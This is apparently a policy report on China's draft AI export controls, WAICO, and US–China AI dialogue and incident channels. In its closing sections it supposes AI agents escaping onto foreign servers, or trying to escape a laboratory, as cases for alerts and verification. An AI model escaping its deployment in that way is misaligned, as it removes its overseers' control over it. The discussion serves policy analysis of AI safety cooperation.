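On 7 July Reuters reported that Chinese officials had spent the previous month discussing limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. According to the report, the commerce ministry led the meetings and the NDRC attended (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). The two agencies and the three companies named as participants did not answer Reuters' questions. Some of the report's claims had more sources than others.

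| Claim | Who said so in July | Is it in the October draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about overseas access | Three unnamed people | The ministry says it consulted "major companies", without naming them |
| Limits could cover both closed and more open models | Two of them | Yes, with easy licences for open releases |
| Leaking or stealing AI technology could become a national security offence | One of them | No |
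| The state could restrict who funds AI start-ups | One of them | No |

Two of the sources and another person also said China was investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws. This remains unconfirmed.

In May, a group of legal scholars discussed rules for open-source AI. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, which offered a public clue to official thinking. The scholars proposed a simple filing for basic tools and a security review for more advanced ones. Under their proposal, developers could release the most sensitive frontier models only within China or not at all. The government has since chosen a much milder approach.

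Later in July, *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (Yang, 2026) reported that the measures might appear in the next revision of China's export control catalogue and would also target foreign purchases of start-ups. The October draft did both, so the unnamed sources seem to have been broadly right.

### What the October draft covers

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. According to the commerce ministry's notes on the 2025 revision, nobody may export a technology on the prohibited list, and exporting one on the restricted list requires a licence. Companies may export any other technology once they have registered the contract.

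On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions in Announcement No. 48. Twenty-three concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The ministries want to prohibit 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26.

Rong sets out many of the technical thresholds. The main AI entries look like this:

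| Technology | Proposed rule | What brings it under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI to generate and mutate malicious code | Prohibited | The purpose of the technology |
| Large models trained on China's "core data" | Prohibited | The training data |
| Agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited | The use, plus a high level of performance |
| Using AI to help find software flaws | Licence | The purpose of the technology |
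| Large models trained on "important data" | Licence | The training data |
| Core technology of other large models | Licence | At least 10²⁶ computing operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten |
| Other advanced agents | Licence | For example, reliably planning a task of 20 or more steps, or choosing correctly among 200 or more outside tools |

In Chinese data law, "core data" is a more sensitive category than "important data". Chips and clusters appear only on the restricted list. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions designs for AI chips with stacked components among the additions.

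A large model is restricted if it meets any one of the three tests in the table. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 qualify because they each have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but qualifies because it ranks among the world's top ten. The ranking test is the strangest, since a model could stop being restricted because foreign competitors had overtaken it, without becoming any less capable.

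The Biden administration used the same figure of 10²⁶ operations in its rule on model weights.

The entry on malicious code is harder to apply. It clearly covers a program built only to write viruses, but a good general-purpose model can also write them if its safeguards fail. GLM-5.3, for example, can turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks. Officials could stop the export of almost any strong coding model by reading the entry broadly, but a narrow reading would miss the models that a foreign attacker is most likely to want.

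### What counts as an export

In a question-and-answer text published with the draft, the commerce ministry's spokesperson said the key question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to a place outside it. Installing a restricted model on foreign servers is therefore an export, but using it from abroad through an API, a website, an app or other online software is not, nor is running a lightweight version on a local device.

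Some exports would get an automatic licence or similar treatment, which the ministry describes as 即报即出, roughly "declare it and ship it". These exports include publishing AI technology as open source, using a data centre that a Chinese company builds and runs abroad, manufacturing chips abroad and doing joint research with foreign resources. A model hosted in a company's own overseas cloud can also qualify, because the ministry considers the risk easier to control there.

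The draft does not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. By Rong's reading, it therefore places no real restrictions on the published versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it does restrict ERNIE 5.0, which is a closed model.

These are plans, but since 16 October companies have already had to register any export of a listed technology with the commerce ministry in advance. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, also describes it in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The requirement applies when a company sells a technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. It also covers deals that were under way when the announcement came out, and the ministry can add other situations by notice.

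The company has to work out whether its technology is on the list. It then gives the ministry the names of the exporter and recipient, and the technology's destination, purpose and approximate cost. Registration is not a licence, and the announcement does not require companies to wait for approval. But the ministry now learns about such deals, including any like the sale of Manus, before they close.

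DeepSeek and MiniMax used the system within a week. On 22 October, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said that both had registered open releases and overseas licensing, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Foreigners had been using DeepSeek's models long before the registration, so it did not open a new market.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. No final list seems to have appeared by early December, so the details may still change.

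### A bank in Kuala Lumpur

Suppose a Chinese developer has a closed model with 2.5 trillion parameters, trained on ordinary data, and a bank in Malaysia wants to use it to check loan applications.

The bank might ask for a copy on its own servers, so that customers' financial records stay in the building. The developer would then have to send the model's weights from China to Malaysia. It currently has to register such a deal, and under the draft it would need a licence. Installing the model in its own data centre near Kuala Lumpur would also be an export, but the developer could expect an automatic licence. US rules might be a bigger obstacle, because the advanced chips for such a data centre have generally needed a US licence since November.

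If the bank sends its loan applications through an API to the developer's servers in China, no restricted technology leaves China, so the bank needs no permission under the draft, even though the same model checks the same loans. But its customers' records would go to China, and Malaysian regulators may object to that more than they would to the model running in Malaysia.

The developer might also publish the weights. Publishing them counts as an export, so the developer would register it today and apply for an automatic licence under the final rules. Once the weights are public, the draft no longer covers them. The bank could then download the model, install it on the servers that would otherwise have needed a licence, and pass copies to anyone.

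| What the developer does | Rule since 16 October | Rule under the draft | Rule under an order like the US one of June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the model on the bank's servers | Register | Licence | Licence |
| Installs it in its own Malaysian data centre | Probably register | Automatic licence | Licence before foreigners can use it |
| Lets the bank use it through an API | None | None | Licence |
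| Publishes the weights | Register | Automatic licence, then none | Licence, which in effect rules out publication |

### How the draft differs from the American order

The US order of June 2026 restricted foreigners' use of two models, wherever they were, while the Chinese draft does not restrict use. Under an American-style order, the Malaysian bank would have lost access to the API as well as the copy on its servers, and a Malaysian student in Beijing would have lost API access too.

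The draft is also more predictable than the restriction on Anthropic. A developer can count its model's parameters to see whether the limit applies, and it had a month to object to that limit. Anthropic learned of its restriction by letter and had no such opportunity. The ministry can demand registration by notice, which resembles an is-informed letter, but the notice requires the developer to file a form and does not ban access.

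The Biden administration's rule on model weights is a better American comparison for the rule China is now writing. Both cover the transfer of the model itself and exempt models whose weights are public. Washington has since dropped its rule. China's would be broader, because it would cover agents and list technologies that could not be transferred even with a licence.

Americans still have much easier access to Chinese AI than Chinese people have to American AI. Americans can use Kimi online or download it, while Anthropic's terms bar people in China from using Claude.

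### Is Beijing contradicting itself?

Ten days after the Reuters report, Xi told the Shanghai conference that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Tan notes the awkward timing and sees two competing goals, as Beijing wants to control its most valuable technology while making the rest of the world depend on Chinese AI.

China has mostly kept its models open so far, contrary to the charge that it preaches openness while closing them. The draft does not restrict online use and makes open release easy. The government is also still pushing its companies to expand abroad. On 21 August the CAC published a plan for 2026 to 2030 to help Chinese digital and AI companies compete internationally, which the Trivium China Podcast discussed a few days later.

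An official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) listed export controls under "technological hegemony". Six weeks later, the commerce ministry defended China's own export controls by saying that all major economies have them and that China was following international practice. That defence is hard to reconcile with calling American controls hegemony.

The proposed solar entries would prohibit exports of production technology for perovskite solar modules and require licences for large polysilicon plants, partly on national security grounds. As the spokesperson explained, solar technology now has uses in spacecraft, defence and unmanned equipment, but most solar panels go on roofs and in fields. China objects when the United States treats an ordinary technology as a weapon because an army could also use it, and the solar entries are a fairly clear example of China doing the same.

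The spokesperson defended the revision as routine, said it was aimed at no particular country and stressed that most AI technology would remain free to export. The controls do not cover products made with the listed technologies, so a Malaysian company could still buy the solar panels even if it could not buy the process for making them. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics, quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), notes that in most cases an export control is not a ban.

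This defence shows that the Chinese controls are narrower than the June order, but not that they differ in principle from American controls on chips, which also allow some sales under licence. Beijing can no longer argue convincingly that security is a bad reason for restricting technology, though it can still argue that Washington goes too far.

### Misuse, know-how or bargaining power

The official reason for the AI controls is safety. The spokesperson began with AI's "inherent and secondary risks" and ended with keeping AI always under human control. Both phrases, which the ministry used to justify export controls, come from the paragraph of Xi's Shanghai speech that objects to overstretching national security.

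The concern about misuse is probably sincere. The ministry warned that criminals or other hostile groups could use AI-made malicious code against power grids and government systems, and two of Reuters' sources said officials were deeply worried about Mythos. The entries on malicious code and software flaws fit this concern. Not restricting API access can fit it too, because developers can still cut off API customers.

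But safety does not explain the easy licences for open source, since nobody can take back published weights. A government worried mainly about misuse would check a new open-weight model with strong hacking capabilities more carefully than a copy for one bank in Kuala Lumpur. The draft, at least as the ministry explains it, does the opposite, and the spokesperson mentioned no safety test that a model must pass before its developer gets the automatic licence.

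The wish to keep know-how in China explains more of the draft. A customer who uses an API gets answers without learning how the developer built the model. A buyer of the company gets its engineers, code and training methods. The draft covers such a purchase but not API access. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That makes sense for protecting a lead but much less for preventing harm, because viruses written with an old tool can still damage a hospital that has not updated its computers.

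The catalogue's history supports this reading. Until 2025, the prohibited list included traditional Chinese building techniques, which pose no obvious danger. The ministry removed them that year and added methods for making battery materials to the catalogue, an industry in which Chinese companies are strong. Global Times' experts openly say the new draft is partly meant to keep core technologies from leaving China, and Rong calls it the start of a stage in which "technological sovereignty" comes first.

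Here too, open source is only a partial exception, because a company can publish a model's weights and keep much of its know-how. The weights help competitors, but they don't include the training data or the failed experiments that taught the developer what works. Open release also brings Chinese models users and influence that they might not get otherwise. In July the Trivium China Podcast named the competitiveness of Chinese models as one of the priorities that Beijing had to balance against security risks.

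The draft's timing suggests that it may be meant to give China bargaining power. It came shortly after China and the United States agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and begin talks on AI. Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist quoted by China Money Network, said the draft showed how fragile the truce was and warned that Washington might retaliate. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also links the draft to China's rivalry with the United States. Registration would help China in a negotiation because the ministry would learn which foreign companies want which Chinese technologies.

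Still, reports of a revised catalogue go back to July, so the autumn trade talks cannot have prompted it. The AI entries also give China little leverage over Americans as long as they can use Chinese models online and download the best ones. The solar entries probably give it more, since foreign manufacturers that want Chinese production methods have fewer alternatives.

China's main motive therefore seems to be protecting know-how, though it also has a real but narrower concern about cyberattacks. Bargaining power is more likely a welcome side effect, and China could use it with other countries as well as the United States. The ministry has promised to ease exports for cooperation among members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the intergovernmental body that China launched in Shanghai in July. Joining may make it easier for a government to get restricted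 technology that a bank in a non-member country has to apply for.

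## The dispute in international bodies and US–China talks

WAICO is China's main offer to countries that fear missing out on AI. China has also argued its case directly to the United States. By early December 2026, their talks had produced a dialogue and a planned alert channel, but the US had not eased its limits.

### A new organisation in Shanghai

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation on AI and its global governance. Its objectives include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice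 from the RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities.

The first signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Laos. MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also lists Brazil and Serbia, and gives totals of ten African and twelve Asian countries. CCTV News reported that eight more governments signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November WAICO had 38 founding members.

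The organisation had not yet started normal work. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, and on 9 November foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to do so. Xinhua quoted Guo as saying that China would keep working to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical help for developing countries.

The foreign ministry's account of the agreement mentions no power to inspect a model, write binding rules or overturn a country's export controls. The United States is not a member, so WAICO cannot get American chips for Tanzania. It can help with things China controls, and the Chinese commerce ministry has already promised to ease exports of restricted technology for cooperation among members.

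Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed WAICO as a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative and said that neither a few countries nor a few companies can govern AI. WAICO can fairly be judged by the same principle, since China proposed it, hosts it and has far stronger AI companies than the other members.

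Kendra Schaefer, in DigiChina's forum, sees WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, and as a way to move developing countries onto Chinese technology. China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology had little success, but she thinks WAICO is more attractive because many developing countries can't afford the leading American models and don't want to follow rules that others wrote. In July, however, she wanted a broader range of countries to sign before she was convinced. Eight more countries have since signed, but none of them has a leading AI company.

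### Training places and regional centres

Xi's other offers would come from China itself. Besides the 5,000 training and seminar places and the weather-warning system, China plans AI "application cooperation centers" with six groups of countries, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The groups are BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the Arab League, the African Union, ASEAN (Southeast Asia), and CELAC (Latin America and the Caribbean).

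The training offer is small. If 130 developing countries shared the places equally, each would get about 38 over five years, or fewer than eight a year. That could staff a small government AI office but not a national industry. The centres might matter more, but the ministry's summary of the speech does not specify their budget, location or computing power. If each group gets one centre, the African Union's 55 members would share a single centre.

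Still, Johanna Costigan argues in DigiChina's forum that promises like these probably carry more weight in countries without a frontier laboratory, which is most of the world. She also questions China's promise to respect other cultures, because she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build its own language model. Taiwan is building the model from government data, the island's minority languages and traditional Chinese characters, partly to depend less on Chinese models.

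### Pax Silica

George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told the Associated Press that WAICO could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica. Pax Silica is a US-led initiative that dates from late 2025, and its members include Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*).

Pax Silica is about who supplies the materials, factories and equipment behind AI, while WAICO is about who gets to use AI and who has a say in its rules.

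| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | China | United States |
| Members | 38 founding members, including Russia, Indonesia and Vietnam | 22 other countries and the European Union, including Japan, Britain and India |
| Purpose | Cooperation on AI and its governance | AI supply chains that exclude China |
| For a country with no frontier laboratory | A seat in a new organisation, and perhaps easier licences for Chinese technology | A place in the supply chain, if it has something to supply |
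| Main weakness | Not yet working, and dependent on China | Little for countries without useful industry or minerals |

If Tanzania wanted AI to help rural clinics read chest X-rays, it would need a model, chips to run it and people to maintain the system. It can already download a Chinese open-weight model without joining anything. WAICO might help it get a more advanced closed model, and some of its engineers might train in China. Pax Silica might bring investment if Tanzania had a mine or factory that chipmakers needed, but that would help the economy more than the clinics.

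Neither group promises advanced chips. Washington decides who gets them case by case, partly on political grounds. MITSMR Middle East reports, for example, that the United States relaxed its chip limits for the United Arab Emirates after the UAE supported it in the Iran conflict.

Southeast Asian countries have responded in different ways. The Philippines joined Pax Silica, while Indonesia, Laos, Brunei and Vietnam joined WAICO. The prime ministers of Thailand and Cambodia spoke at the Shanghai conference. Reports of the WAICO signings do not list Singapore, though they list only some of the members.

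For several of these countries, the November chip rule probably matters more than membership of either group. Its licence requirement covers Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The stated reason was the risk of resale, though Indonesia and Brazil might suspect that Washington was punishing them for joining WAICO. A government that depends on both Chinese models and American chips has good reason to avoid choosing sides, and the foreign ministry's account of WAICO includes no rule against members also joining Pax Silica.

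### Beijing's terms in August

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, gave the clearest statement of Chinese terms on 30 August. It said that "substantive" talks could begin only after the United States proved that its AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

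The post also called for all parties to jointly draw a clear line between real security threats and mere technological competition. This would give Beijing a say in which American limits counted as security measures, and so turn the complaint about overstretching national security into a negotiating demand.

The account also accused Anthropic, which had cut off Chinese-controlled companies the year before, of bad behaviour. By criticising Anthropic, Beijing could object to American limits without attacking Trump a few weeks before Xi's visit to Washington.

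Bloomberg describes the account as a frequent channel for official thinking, but it is not a ministry, so the government could drop its terms without embarrassment. Washington could hardly have met the first term in time, because Congress was not going to pass a general law on frontier models in three weeks. Equal rules would also have been awkward for China, because its binding rules barely cover models that laboratories use only internally.

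The Chinese and US teams still discussed AI during trade consultations just before the summit, and the Chinese side called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Beijing either had never meant the August terms as strict conditions or had dropped them.

### The Washington summit

Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September. Xi said their countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and keep its development "always under human control", a phrase he had used in Shanghai. Earlier that day, Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Trump said he wanted to preserve the American lead.

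The US and China reached a modest agreement. The White House released its text late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In both quoted passages, the countries set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and say they will create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither passage mentions chips or access to models.

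The US and Chinese accounts differ in small ways. The White House said the sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. The White House promised the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese text says "in November".

Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs but quoted analysts who valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. China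 later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

### From Washington to Shenzhen

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, explained more fully what Washington wanted. He expected the two sides to compare good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", which is close to Xi's own demand. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the countries, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

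A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on chips for data centres took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two leaders holding hands and hugging briefly, while the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

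Accounts of what the leaders agreed on in Shenzhen come mostly from one side. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted humans always to take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would be much broader than Xi's 2024 understanding with Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but BigGo is a news aggregator and does not explain what they are. It also reports that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The White House now uses that word for all AI, so they could have been talking about anything from office chatbots to machines far more intelligent than people.

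| Point | Who announced it | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments, in writing | Whether the Shenzhen meeting counted as the November exchange |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing | Which incidents, who staffs it, what follows an alert |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" | The White House | Whether China agreed, since its text uses "AI" |
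| Comparing tests before release | Bessent, as something he expected | Whether it has started |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent, after Shenzhen | Which decisions, and what "involved" means |
| "Minimum guardrails" | News reports | Almost everything |

In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). If the report of minimum guardrails is right, Trump's position had changed since September. He would accept some limits he had negotiated directly with Xi, but not limits from an international body. That position allows for the bilateral dialogue but leaves very little room for WAICO or a UN agreement that binds the United States.

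The next chance to settle details was a fourth summit, expected in December at the G20 meeting in Miami.

### Can China trade safety for access?

The August post and Qing Yuan's November essay in *Qiushi* both link safety cooperation to American limits. China could offer to cooperate more on safety if Washington eased access to chips or models. Washington would rather discuss shared dangers separately and leave export controls to officials who treat them as a security matter.

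So far the United States has largely got what it wanted. China accepted the dialogue and the channel in September without any published US concession on access, and it kept talking in November even though the United States had just tightened its chip rules. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi was still proposing cooperation on AI the day before the Shenzhen meeting. China's patience may not last, since analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the chip limits to test the improved relationship.

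China cannot easily use basic safety cooperation as leverage because it benefits too. If a Chinese AI agent escaped onto servers in Oregon, a warning from Beijing would protect American companies, but it would also make Washington less likely to mistake the agent for a Chinese attack. A threat to withhold the warning would therefore be hard to believe. Xiaomeng Lu makes a similar point in DigiChina's forum, calling AI safety one of the few areas where American and Chinese interests may be starting to overlap.

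China has a stronger case for asking for something in return when cooperation hurts its interests. For example, if the United States asked Chinese developers to delay publishing the weights of models with strong hacking skills, the developers would lose users abroad, and China would lose some of the influence that open models bring.

Exchanging chips for a halt to publishing weights would be difficult because the United States could not take back chips already in a Chinese data centre if a developer resumed publishing the following month. Rented computing power would suit such a deal better because the provider can cut it off, but the November rule restricted such rentals. American promises are also easy to reverse. Commerce Secretary Lutnick needed only a letter to end foreigners' access to Fable 5.

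It is also unclear which kind of access Beijing wants most. Beijing has required import licences for the H200 chips that Washington agreed to sell, and its security minister worries about Chinese users entering secrets into foreign AI products. It seems more likely to ask for more advanced chips and fewer blacklisted companies than for access to Claude.

Washington also links safety and access to some extent. Uren's account of the planned blacklist suggests that Washington will hold back restrictions to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. China may therefore gain more from good relations in general than from explicitly trading safety for access.

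### What they could discuss without sharing a model

Most of the subjects Bessent named do not require anyone to hand over a model or its weights. They vary widely in how well one side could verify what the other told it.

| Subject | What each side would share | How the other could check |
|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | What happened, where, and how to recognise the system involved | Search its own networks for the same signs |
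| Tests before release | Methods and pass marks | Run the same tests on open-weight models |
| Refusing dangerous requests | Types of request that models should refuse | Try agreed requests on the other side's public services |
| Humans in military decisions | Rules on who must approve what | Joint exercises and records after an accident, both weak checks |
| Protecting weights from theft | Security standards | Auditors whom both sides accept |
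| Limits on training | The size and purpose of large training runs | Inspectors in data centres and a count of chips |

An incident alert is the easiest place to start, but the country that receives one has to decide whether to believe it, because a government that had launched a cyberattack could claim that an AI agent had escaped. A useful alert would therefore include enough detail for the other side to find and block the agent. An attacker would not want to reveal that detail, so sharing it would be evidence of good faith.

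A lack of reports is much harder to check, because neither government can tell whether the other has had no incidents or has kept them quiet. Each may also know little about what happens in its own country's laboratories. Under China's reporting rules, for instance, the Chinese government might never hear about an AI agent that tried to escape and failed. Whoever answers the channel on the Chinese side also needs some authority over laboratories, which the foreign ministry lacks.

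Open-weight models would make it fairly easy to compare tests. Chinese and American testers could both download Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, run the same test for hacking skills and see whether their scores matched. If one side found a danger that the other missed, both would learn something about their methods. They would have to keep the exact questions secret from developers, who could otherwise train their models to pass.

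Checking whether a model refuses dangerous requests does require access to it. American officials can use Kimi's website to check whether it will help with a nerve agent, but Anthropic's terms stop Chinese officials from doing the same with Claude. A small exception for official testers would solve this. It would give China no model weights and very little commercial benefit, though Anthropic would have to monitor the accounts for distillation. Both governments could also see how a narrow trade of access for safety worked before trying a larger one.

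The promise about military decisions is far harder to verify. If software picks a target and an officer has five seconds to approve it, a human has been involved, but an outside observer can't tell from the strike whether the officer read the screen. The two armed forces could agree on how much time and information the officer must have, and could show each other the procedure in an exercise, but each would still have to trust the other's account of what happened in a war.

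Limits on training would need the most intrusive checks. An inspector could count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use without seeing any model weights, but might still need to examine some of what the machines were running to learn whether a model was helping to build its successor. China would have to admit foreigners to data centres that the United States is trying to keep short of chips, and would have good reason to fear that the chip count would help Washington enforce its export controls.
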